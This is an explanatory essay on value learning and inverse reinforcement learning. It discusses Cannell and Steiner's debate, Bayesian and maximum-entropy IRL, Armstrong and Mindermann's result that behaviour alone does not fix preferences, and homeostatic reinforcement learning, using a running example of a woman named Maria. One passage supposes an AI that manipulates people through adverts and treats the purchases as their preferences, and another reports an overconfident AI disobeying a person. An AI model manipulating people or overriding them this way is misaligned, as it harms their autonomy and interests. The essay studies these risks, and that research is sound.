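# Do Learned Models of Human Values Need Language-Level Concepts of Value?

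## What does it mean for a model of human values to use a concept of value?

Value learning means building an AI system that learns what people value instead of working from a written list. The system draws on what people do, what they write or how they rate its work, and forms an internal representation of what they care about. Brian Christian (2025), in an essay on AI and caregiving, describes the task as putting human values into a numerical form that a machine-learning system can pursue. Researchers disagree about what the representation has to contain. It may need concepts that people would recognise and have names for, such as preference or welfare, or the system may manage with whatever representation it happens to learn, as infants and animals seem to when they work out what those around them want.

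In *What is ambitious value learning?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the usual reason for learning values. People are unlikely to come up with a good specification just by thinking hard, because even small errors in it can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The specification is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which the agent tries to increase over time. Many writers use "utility function" to mean much the same thing. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function that would explain it.

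### Cannell and Steiner

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), known as "LOVE in a simbox", proposed raising AI agents in simulated worlds full of other agents and testing there whether they become altruistic. Cannell argues that an agent that has to cooperate and compete with others must predict their emotions, intentions and plans. Its world model, the part of the system that predicts what will happen, will therefore come to include compact sub-models of those others and their goals, which makes value learning "something we get for free". The hard part, for Cannell, is then connecting what the agent has learned about others' goals to its own motivation.

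Charlie Steiner, who had written a series of posts on value learning, objected in the comments. He doubted that an AI's model would automatically contain what people roughly mean by "human values", or even "human actions", because there are so many other ways to model the part of the world that has humans in it. An AI might model a person as a mechanism that keeps oxygen, water and vitamins in balance, as a collection of small drives that each want something while the person as a whole wants nothing, or as atoms obeying physics. It might count the person's clothes and phone as part of the agent. Even if it modeled humans as agents with values, it might equate those values with whatever their purchases reveal. If developers asked such a system what people value, its answer would describe the wrong thing.

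The worry goes back to an earlier post by Steiner, *The AI is the model*. There he considered the hope that preferences could be a separate component, purely about what a person wants, that one could plug into a planning AI. But he found that there is no one true utility function to assign to "the globs of atoms we call humans". To see desires in them, an observer has to choose a suitable level of abstraction, and no single level is the true one.

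Cannell answered that Steiner seemed to have in mind a language model that one queries, while he himself meant a system built like a whole brain, in which language is one module and not the most important one for alignment. He argued that brains do not model other brains as homeostatic mechanisms or as having revealed preferences, and that these are linguistic abstractions that have little to do with how neural circuits represent other agents. As evidence, he pointed out that empathy and altruism existed long before anyone had these concepts.

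Steiner conceded that evolution reliably produces theory of mind, the ability to predict or explain others by what they want, know and believe. An AI that learned in something like our ancestral environment would probably draw the boundary around a human being about where we do. But Steiner argued that human theory of mind suits the needs and abilities of human ancestors. An AI from another ecological niche, or one whose learning algorithm allowed more memorisation than evolution does, would develop a different theory of mind.

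He also denied that his examples depended on words. People use such models all the time without putting them into words, and using one feels like perceiving the world. Someone who says that birds fly south to avoid winter seems to be reporting a fact about birds, but "winter" is the speaker's own category, used to describe the birds' goals. A mind that lacked some way of seeing things that humans find natural might therefore build a model of our values with entire dimensions missing, while a mind with extra ways of seeing might draw distinctions that we don't.

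The two ended fairly close together. Steiner's main worry was no longer that an AI would fail to find the right abstraction, partly because he had come to think that different minds would roughly converge on what it means to empower someone, or increase that person's influence over the future. Cannell accepted that an AI might have trouble forming accurate models of human motivation, and saw this as another reason to build AIs like brains. They agreed on a good deal but never specified what "having the concept" would mean, with Cannell arguing mostly about words and Steiner mostly about where a model draws the boundaries of its concepts.

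### Preference, welfare and homeostasis

An example helps to distinguish the terms. Maria comes home on winter evenings to a cold flat and turns the thermostat up to 28 degrees. A home assistant meant to learn what she values records this for a month.

A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes that someone attributes to an agent. For example, Maria might rank a warm flat above a cold one. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices alone a revealed preference. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it can differ from what the person chooses. If Maria left the heating off to save money and fell ill, her choice would have been bad for her welfare. Homeostasis means keeping some quantity near a set point, where both too little and too much are bad. Maria's body regulates its temperature this way whether or not she thinks about it.

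### Four levels

A system could "have" any of these concepts in at least four senses.

- It has a word. It can use "prefers" or "wants" in sentences, so that a language model, given the assistant's records, can write that Maria likes a warm flat.
- It has a slot that its designers labelled. They wrote a place for value into the program, named it "reward" or "utility", and left the learning process to fill in the numbers. IRL works in this way.
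- It has a learned latent variable. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses in its predictions but does not directly observe. Here nobody built a slot, but training produced some internal quantity that tracks what Maria is after and does the work that the word does for us.
- It has only a mapping from situations to predicted actions. A cold flat in the evening leads to a dial at 28, and nothing inside the system corresponds to a reason.

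A system can have one of these without the others. Cannell's simulated agents have a slot without a word. In a reply to *Blog post review*, a November 2022 assessment of the proposal, Cannell remarked that the agents should not be aware of concepts like utility functions, although his design gives each agent a utility function. Conversely, a language model might write fluently about preferences but use something else to forecast a particular person's behaviour. A number's label also doesn't guarantee that the number represents what the label describes. If the assistant's designers create a number named "preferred temperature" and fit it to Maria's thermostat settings, the result will be 28, which may well not be the temperature she prefers.

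The learned variable is the hardest of the four to define, since almost any internal quantity that correlates with behaviour could count as one. It is reasonable to require that the variable stay the same when the situation changes and combine with the person's beliefs to produce an action. The system then predicts an action *a* = *f*(*w*, *b*, *s*), where *w* is what the person wants, *b* is what the person believes and *s* is the situation. The bare mapping is *a* = *g*(*s*). For one person whose wants and beliefs hold steady, a suitable *g* can fit a month of records exactly as well as *f*, but the two differ when wants or beliefs change. If Maria reads the heating manual, a system with *f* can revise *b* and leave *w* unchanged, while a system with *g* has to collect new records.

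Efficiency also pushes a model towards *f*, independently of words. Suppose people prefer one of three temperatures, hold one of two beliefs about heaters, and live in one of ten kinds of flat. A table of what each sort of person does in each kind of flat has sixty entries. A model that stores the parts separately needs only fifteen values and a rule for combining them. Cannell's claim that a world model will learn "efficient" sub-models of other agents presumably rests on this kind of reduction. Thane Ruthenis similarly argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that "what this agent values" looks like a natural abstraction, which should appear in the world model of any agent that models another. But Ruthenis adds that people in particular may be too incoherent and too confused about their own values for the phrase to stand for anything concrete.

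Another gap in the argument from economy is that it is only a reason to expect some compact variable, and many compact variables are not ones people would pick. A model that treated Maria and her flat as a single object that warms up every evening would forecast the gas bill very well without representing Maria as someone who wants anything. Steiner's human-plus-phone is the same kind of case.

### Four jobs

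Whether a system needs a concept of value depends on what it would use the concept for. The least demanding use is predicting behaviour. If the assistant only has to predict tomorrow's dial setting, and tomorrow resembles today, the bare mapping is enough.

Predicting Maria's behaviour is not enough to separate her values from her beliefs and mistakes. Suppose she sets the thermostat to 28 because she thinks a higher setting heats the flat faster. With an ordinary on-off boiler it does not, because the boiler runs at the same rate until the room reaches the set temperature. She wants the flat to reach about 20 degrees soon. An assistant that takes 28 as her wish will overheat her home every evening, even if it predicts her behaviour perfectly.

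More observation is of limited help. If Maria turns the dial down once the room reaches 20, she may hold the false belief, or she may know how boilers work and want less heat once she has warmed up. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, reports a general result that an observer cannot deduce an agent's reward function or its degree of rationality from its behaviour, or even from its complete policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. According to Armstrong, knowing the agent's full algorithm would not be enough either. People can infer these things about one another because they share what he calls an empathy module, which models other people's motives and rationality and is quite similar from person to person. So to infer wants from behaviour, a system needs variables for both wants and beliefs, as well as a decision model, which is an assumption about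 how the two produce action that the behaviour itself does not supply.

The same problem arises when people grade an AI's work, because they may approve of something the AI didn't actually do. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) observe that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. They propose modeling what the evaluator believes the system did to interpret the feedback better.

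Another job of a concept of value is to extend values to new situations. Suppose Maria spends a week in a hotel room with a fan heater that has two settings, low and high. The mapping has no entry for this heater, but a variable that amounts to "about 20 degrees, soon" still gives a sensible answer. Then her elderly father moves in, who feels the cold more than she does, and that variable is no longer enough. How she weighs his comfort against her own, or against the bill, never affected the old records, so a system that learned only what it needed to fit those records may be unable to represent this, and the missing dimensions that worried Steiner would then cause harm.

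Language might help a model extend a concept of value to new situations, though it doesn't guarantee this. A comment under *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* describes a thought experiment in which aliens are given labelled examples of people who want to take a walk, then of people who want to braid their hair or to be accepted. After enough rounds, the aliens would arrive at the general concept "want", with edge cases. New situations are often such edge cases. Ruthenis suggests a fallback if the model has no finished concept of human values. The model might still represent the process by which people try to work out their values, such as moral philosophy, and developers could ask the AI to help continue that process.

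The last job is to let designers find and check what the system has learned. Maria, or the company that sold her the assistant, may want to check what it has learned about her values before it acts. A bare mapping gives them only more predicted actions to inspect. A labelled slot is easy to read, even when the number in it is wrong. A learned variable can be accurate but hard to find. Cannell acknowledges this about his own design, where the relevant neurons could lie anywhere among billions and will not fully form until some unknown point in development. He has a proposal for locating them, but the November 2022 reviewer thought the plan as a whole probably rested on optimistic assumptions about how transparent such a system would be, and was unsure whether the agents' inner monologues would translate readily into English. *Finding Goals in the World Model* also starts from a world model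 that already contains information about the human operator, and the task is to work out from it what the operator values. Words matter more for this job than for the others, if only because the searchers have to specify what they are looking for.

### What the age of empathy proves

The premise of Cannell's argument from evolution seems true. Animals responded to one another's distress long before anyone wrote about preferences, so at least some modelling of others doesn't require words, and Steiner never disputed this.

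The argument fails if it is meant to show that brains contain nothing that works as a preference. Homeostasis is on Cannell's list of concepts, yet bodies regulated their temperature and blood sugar for millions of years before physiologists named the process in the twentieth century. When a word was coined is no evidence of how long the thing it names has existed, and a brain could have a variable for what another animal wants without being able to express it.

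Cannell's post depends on such a variable. He holds that theory of mind is or includes inverse reinforcement learning, refers to learned circuits for the utility of external agents, and suggests replacing the AI's own utility function with a weighted average of the utility functions it has simulated for others. A system designed this way would have a learned latent variable for value in the full sense, but no word for it. His remark in the comments is best read as a claim about vocabulary and theory, and read that way it is probably right.

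Empathy's ancient origin is equally compatible with a much simpler mechanism. In Cannell's account, empathy begins with old, innate circuits that detect another creature's emotional state from cues such as facial expression, pupil dilation and tone of voice. An animal that had only those circuits and reacted to their output would map cues to responses without representing what the other animal wanted. Ancient empathy could have worked with or without such a representation, and this may have varied between species. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to set up a case in which what an individual wants conflicts with what it usually does, and then test which of the two an observer expects.

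## What does a system that infers preferences from behaviour assume in advance?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Before the system observes any behaviour, its designers have to give it a way to represent preferences and a rule for how preferences lead to actions.

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward, whereas IRL starts from a policy or samples of it.

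### Three ways to infer a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, so that no other policy would earn the person more. Jordan Alexander gives the condition they derived in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018. Number the actions so that the person always takes action 1. A reward function *R*, written as a list with one number per state, then explains the behaviour if, for every other action *a*,

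(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *P*₁ and *P*ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the two actions, *I* is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The part (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the long-run reward the person can expect from each state by always taking action 1. Multiplying it by *P*₁ − *P*ₐ gives the difference in expected long-run reward between where action 1 leads and where *a* leads, and the condition is that this difference is never negative.

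Many reward functions pass this test. One that is zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added two rules to choose among the possible reward functions. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. A computer can solve the problem efficiently with these rules. But the rules also assume that people have clear reasons for what they do and care about few things, and the observed behaviour is not evidence for either assumption.

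In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each a probability, because more than one can explain the same behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its next action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may value the first state, or it may go there to reach one of the other two.

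Their method starts from a prior, P(*R*), which is the probability of each reward function before any observation. It then needs a decision model, which gives the probability that someone with that reward function takes a particular action:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking *a* and acting optimally from then on. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best action. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

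Bayes' rule combines the two. After some observed actions, the probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to each action:

P(*R* | actions) ∝ P(*R*) × P(*a*₁ | *R*) × P(*a*₂ | *R*) × …

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person tries to maximise total reward, and so never acts at random just to explore, and that the person's policy doesn't change with time or experience. They prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function if the behaviour is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero, so its rules for choosing among reward functions act as a prior.

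In tests on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the researchers had programmed the simulated agents in these tests to pursue a reward, so there was a true reward to recover even though the agents made mistakes. One agent was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it had finished learning, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead.

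Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied real people. They collected satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and looked for a weight for each count. Their decision model gives the probability of a whole route:

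P(route) ∝ exp(θ · *f*),

where *f* is the list of counts and θ the list of weights. When the researchers gave the model the start and destination of trips it had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the driver's actual one. A model in which drivers simply take the fastest route managed 72.4 per cent, and one that applied the noisy-choice formula separately at each turn managed 77.3 per cent.

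The whole-route and turn-by-turn models predict almost equally well, but they can imply different things about what drivers want. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin along the same road. The whole-route model predicts that a third of drivers take each route. The turn-by-turn model predicts that half take the separate route and a quarter take each of the others, because it treats the first junction as a choice between two options of equal value.

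Both models can also be used in reverse, to infer preferences from behaviour. If drivers use each route a third of the time, the whole-route model implies that they like all three equally. Under the turn-by-turn model with β = 1, the fact that two thirds of drivers choose the shared road implies that they value each route along it more than the other route by ln 2, or about 0.69. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the decision model.

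A refinement called maximum causal entropy IRL had become the most popular formulation by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

### Where the concept of preference sits

In a 2018 interview, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on IRL as a doctoral student at Berkeley, described it as a way of modelling behaviour with a built-in bias (Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*). The bias is to treat the person as an agent with a goal, and it determines how the system generalises. For example, the taxi drivers' weights would still give a prediction if Pittsburgh opened a new road.

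The concept of preference is part of the program's structure. *R* or θ is a variable that the designers labelled, and it works as a preference because of its place in the formula, where a higher number makes an action more probable. The word itself is unnecessary, since a programmer could rename "reward" to "x17" throughout and the system would compute the same values and make the same predictions.

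The designers also decide which preferences the system can represent. Ziebart and colleagues' weights can represent a dislike of left turns but not a fondness for the river view, and they stay the same whether or not the driver is hungry. Leaving out things that a person cares about can do harm. Hadfield-Menell reports a study in which an AI assumed that a person cared about only a few things. The AI became overconfident in its estimates and disobeyed the person more often than it should have.

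The most ambitious use of IRL is to learn representations of human preferences from raw observations of behaviour (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Even this use requires someone to assume how the reward relates to the policy.

### An apple and a slice of cake

Suppose that the canteen at Maria's office offers an apple or a slice of cake every day, and she takes the apple three days in four. With only two options, the noisy-choice formula becomes

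P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*D*)),

where *D* is the value of the apple to her minus the value of the cake. Setting this to three quarters gives β*D* = ln 3, or about 1.10. Her choices fix the product of β and *D* but neither of the two separately, as these three descriptions of her show.

| β | *D* | Description of Maria | P(apple) | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.10 | Prefers apples and sometimes slips | 3/4 | Apple |
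| 0.1 | +11.0 | Strongly prefers apples but chooses carelessly | 3/4 | Apple |
| −1 | −1.10 | Prefers cake but tends to choose against her preference | 3/4 | Cake |

Observing more of Maria's lunches does not help. Suppose the system starts out 99 per cent sure that β is 1 and 1 per cent sure that it is −1, and that its prior treats a liking for apples and an equal liking for cake as equally probable. Whatever Maria chooses is then equally probable under either value of β, so after a thousand lunches the system is still exactly 99 per cent sure that β is 1, as its designers set it to be at the start.

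The difference between the two theories doesn't matter to a caterer deciding how many apples to order. Armstrong similarly observes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two theories in physics make exactly the same predictions, we could use either one to make them. But an assistant that fetches Maria's lunch will bring the apple if it uses one theory and the cake if it uses the other.

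The third Maria is also possible. Someone on a diet may take the apple most days while wanting the cake, and people disagree about whether she is acting against her preference or following a stronger one.

For plans of several steps, changing the sign of β doesn't quite produce the mirror image, because *Q* assumes that the person acts well in later steps. One can still construct the mirror image by imagining someone who reverses the sign of every reward and then plans to maximise the result.

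### Splitting behaviour in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this kind of example into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the decision model a planner, *p*, and treat it as a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. Explaining someone's behaviour then means finding a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

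Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The one-line proof pairs any *R* with the decision model that returns π whatever the reward. More observation can't help, because they assume the observer already knows the complete policy.

This problem is worse than the ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about. Some of those are harmless, since adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Others disappear if one can observe an optimal agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when the agent's rationality is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless and more observation doesn't remove it. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever policy an AI follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward function for which its regret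 is at least half the worst possible. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy for that reward function.

The theorem alone is not very surprising, because no learner can learn without assumptions. Scientists usually handle this by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference doesn't solve the problem here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object.

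Three odd explanations fit Maria's behaviour. The first is that she wants nothing and merely has habits. The second is that she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does in each situation. The third is that she values doing anything else and always acts against her values. Each can be written as a program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a few extra lines. Any other explanation also has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these.

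The explanation we want is probably longer, because it also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, change how much that person will pay for goods. To correct for this bias, a model has to specify how strong the bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects this particular person. People's judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. If separating wishes from mistakes depends on such judgements, it requires information that isn't in the behaviour.

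That part of the argument is explicitly a conjecture. The paper supports it only informally, because a formal definition of a reasonable split would nearly solve the problem. The argument about signs is stronger. If *p* and *R* together explain the behaviour, then so do their negatives, which take only two minus signs to write down. So even if someone found a simple description of human reasoning that ruled out all three odd explanations, simplicity still couldn't distinguish what Maria wants from its exact opposite.

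The result does depend on how one measures simplicity. Program length varies with the programming language, and a contrived language could express the intended explanation as a very short program. Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version of the argument that Armstrong wrote, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, something similar about regularisation, the penalties machine-learning researchers use to discourage overcomplicated models. A commenter suggested also requiring that the decision model be quick to compute, since a perfect planner with every bias rewritten as a goal might be slow. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof in an appendix that simplicity still fails to rule out the odd explanations when running time counts towards complexity.

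The wrong split can also make manipulation look like satisfying people's preferences. An AI might show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product and conclude that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare two descriptions of such a case. In one, the people are rational and want whatever they now pursue, while in the other, they want what they always did but the AI has overridden their ability to act on it. Both descriptions fit the purchases. Under the first description, an AI could do well by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

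### When the decision model is slightly wrong

Most designers respond by choosing a plausible decision model and accepting that it is approximate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how accurate that model has to be. They first note that if people are noisily rational or follow the maximum causal entropy model, and the system's model of them is exactly right, IRL will find a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, so the ambiguity that remains is harmless.

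To study errors, Skalse and Abate suppose that the person's true reward *R*\* produces behaviour through one decision model, *g*, while the system assumes another, *f*. The system therefore settles on a reward *R*ₕ for which *f*(*R*ₕ) = *g*(*R*\*). The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a misleading measure of how far *R*ₕ is from *R*\*. Multiplying every reward by 100 can produce a distant list without changing which behaviour is best, while two lists of tiny numbers can be close together even though opposite behaviours are best under them. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. They count *f* as robust to an error only if every reward the system could settle on lies within a chosen distance of the true one.

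They conclude that IRL is highly sensitive, and that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. Getting a single parameter wrong, such as the discount factor, can be enough. Maria's lunches illustrate how. Suppose the cake gives her one unit of pleasure immediately, while the apple gives her *h* units of health a hundred days later. If β = 1 and she picks the apple on three days out of four, then γ¹⁰⁰*h* − 1 = 1.10. A system that assumes a daily discount factor of 0.99 infers that *h* is about 5.7, while one that assumes 0.95 infers about 355. To get Maria the same health benefit tomorrow, the first system would give up five of her slices of cake and the second more than three hundred.

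A system can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake is catastrophic in some cases. Suppose Maria likes apples and cake equally and picks each half the time when both are available, but the canteen runs out of cake every other day. She will take the apple on three days in four. A system that doesn't know about the shortage will infer the same difference of 1.10 as before, although she has no preference.

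The standard models are certainly wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate point out that most IRL research assumes people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk. Behavioural scientists have found that people are often sensitive to risk and that a hyperbolic curve fits their discounting better, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. Researchers have built both findings into IRL. In a 2021 study that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. This result is more encouraging than the theorems, which concern what can go wrong rather than what usually does, but designers still can't tell from it when a model is good enough.

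Hadfield-Menell suggests setting the assumed level of human rationality slightly low. He says that assuming people are more rational lets a system learn more from each choice and so, in principle, help them more, but that overestimating their rationality can lead to quite bad behaviour. With a low β, the system treats a single odd purchase as weak evidence about what Maria wants.

How much this matters depends on the system's purpose. Ziebart and colleagues' method guarantees that the learner's routes match the drivers' average counts, so the learner does as well as the drivers did by their own standards, whatever their true weights are. That may be enough for a system meant to copy a skill, but it isn't enough for one meant to help people avoid their mistakes.

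### What could supply the split

A system could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but this doesn't avoid the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss one such attempt, which relied on assuming either that people are close to noisily rational or that the system can first study behaviour with a known reward. To meet the second assumption, researchers could pay people to win a game and watch how they fall short. They would still have to assume that the players really want to win and that they make the same kinds of mistakes outside the game. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested learning biases from data in 2019, learning the decision model and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded, according to Skalse and Abate, that the approach also has significant practical challenges.

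Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't provide these. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

A commenter on Armstrong's informal version thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. The commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich and had not stabbed anyone, and argued that any reward function that rated stabbing oneself higher was surely wrong. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to rule out but that a great many others remain, and that ruling out enough of them amounts to writing down the right one by hand. Shah added that even a mild assumption, such as that people are good at getting what they want, could be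 false. If our actions were making a dystopian future more likely in some way nobody yet understands, a system that relied on this assumption might infer that we want the dystopia.

The commenter has a point about the sign. Requiring β to be positive rules out the possibility that Maria prefers cake, which is a reasonable assumption for most people's lunches. But it doesn't settle how much each choice matters. Suppose Maria also picks the better of two pension plans three times in four. If β is the same for every decision, the system will infer that the difference between the plans is worth 1.10 to her, the same as the difference between an apple and a slice of cake. Most people would say that the pension matters far more and that she finds pensions hard to judge. If β is 0.01 for pensions, the inferred difference becomes 110. To choose the right β, the system needs information about which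 decisions people find difficult, which the choice frequencies don't contain.

Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He compares this to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We might predict a chess computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett uses the stance to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to find out which preferences to satisfy. Armstrong's theorem with Mindermann implies that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't guarantee finding those preferences.

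Armstrong suggests that evolution built our predictions of other people out of the same machinery as our own goals, which is why we seem to predict people better when we get their wishes right. This makes "she wants the cake" a simple thought for a human, much as "Thor is angry" was once a simple explanation of thunder. Treating everyone as perfectly rational might be simpler for an AI without that machinery, and Armstrong says the AI would not be wrong to do so.

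A commenter called Veedrac objected that people really do prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denied this would be mistaken about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, even giving hotter things lower numbers, but this doesn't make heat subjective.

I think Veedrac's analogy is a good reply to the claim that preferences are only interpretations. We can tell whether a thermometer's reading rises or falls with heat because heat has other effects, such as melting ice. A preference may likewise have effects on a person's emotions or brain that show whether it is for or against something. The theorem about policies doesn't rule this out, because a policy includes only actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent would help. Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls with a very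 strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The program that runs her decision could show which, provided its variables mean what their names suggest.

Even if Maria's preference for cake is an objective fact about her brain, a system can't infer it from her lunches alone, and a system with a scan of her brain would still need to know which activity counts as wanting. Whether the split is a fact to discover or a stance to adopt, the designer has to get it from something other than the record of what she did.

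Steiner reached a similar view by considering the models. A model that assumes people always act optimally assigns them clear but absurd values, because it has to treat every lottery ticket and unfastened seat belt as something they truly wanted. Allowing for laziness and bias makes the model more realistic, but also gives it more ways to explain the same behaviour. Steiner had once hoped that the right model of a human, trained only to predict well, would learn human values automatically. He came to doubt that such a model exists, because any model flexible enough to learn our values could also predict our behaviour without learning them. He concluded that developers may have to train an AI explicitly to think of humans the way humans do.

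This would supply the split, since beliefs and desires are basic parts of how people understand one another. It would also settle many cases like the pension, where we have a rough shared sense of what matters and what is hard. But Steiner noted that it moves the difficulty to the training signal. Developers would need a rule that rewards the AI for modelling people as humans do, and that rule would be far more complicated than the usual penalties for complexity. If they used machine learning to obtain the rule, they would need some way to check that it was the right one. The approach would also carry over our mistakes about one another and the cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

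The theorem still applies if the system asks Maria what she wants, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. To learn from "I really wanted the cake", a system has to assume that people who say such things usually mean them. This assumption is often reasonable and may be very useful, but like a positive β, it is an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Behaviour alone, including speech, doesn't determine a person's values, so designers have to supply the split in some other way. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't require them to do this with words. They could use a sign in a formula, tasks whose goals they already know, or machinery like our own for understanding other people.

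## Does it matter whether a person is described by preferences, welfare or homeostasis?

Maria comes home from a long walk and eats three bowls of pasta, which empties the pot. Her home assistant could describe this as a preference for pasta over no pasta, as her body making up a shortage of energy, or as a meal that was good for her. All three descriptions fit what the assistant saw, but they have different implications for whether it should cook more. If she simply prefers pasta, a fourth bowl is an improvement. If she was making up a shortage, a fourth bowl helps only if three weren't enough. Whether it would be good for her may also depend on things her appetite doesn't reflect, such as a doctor's advice about her blood sugar.

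### Three bowls of pasta

The idea of a shortage has a precise mathematical form. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state with a list of numbers, one for each quantity that its body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. Each quantity has a set point. The drive, *D*, measures how far the animal is from its set points, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which the drive falls:

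*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

Suppose hunger is Maria's only need, each bowl reduces her deficit by one unit, and the drive is the square of the deficit. She starts three units short, so the first bowl lowers the drive from 9 to 4 and is worth 5. The second is worth 3 and the third 1. A fourth bowl would put her one unit over her set point and raise the drive from 0 to 1, so it is worth −1.

Now suppose the assistant can tell how much each bowl benefited her, perhaps from her expression, but assumes that a bowl of pasta always has the same value. The single number that best fits 5, 3 and 1 is their average, 3, so the assistant expects a fourth bowl to be worth 3. It cooks the bowl and leaves her worse off. More evenings like this one would only make it more confident in its estimate.

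The concept of preference isn't to blame for this, because an economist could easily say that Maria prefers pasta when she is hungry and no pasta when she is full. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the two ways of talking can amount to the same thing. If γ is the discount factor and *D*₀ is the drive at the start, then

total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive.

The animal can't change *D*₀, so as long as γ is below 1, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Maria's three bowls add up to 9 whether she eats them tonight or starves for a week first. This is why Keramati and Gutkin think animals have to discount the future to stay healthy.

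Describing a person as seeking reward therefore predicts the same behaviour as describing them as seeking stability, if the reward depends on the state of the body. The assistant went wrong because it left that state out.

### What the assistant has to represent

A model can account for a person's current state without a concept called homeostasis. With the numbers above, a bowl is worth 2*d* − 1, where *d* is the current deficit. An assistant with a latent variable that falls by one at each bowl and rises between meals can learn this rule from the values 5, 3 and 1, and it will predict −1 for the fourth bowl. The variable is learned, and nobody has to name it. Jays seem to track something like it when they feed a mate.

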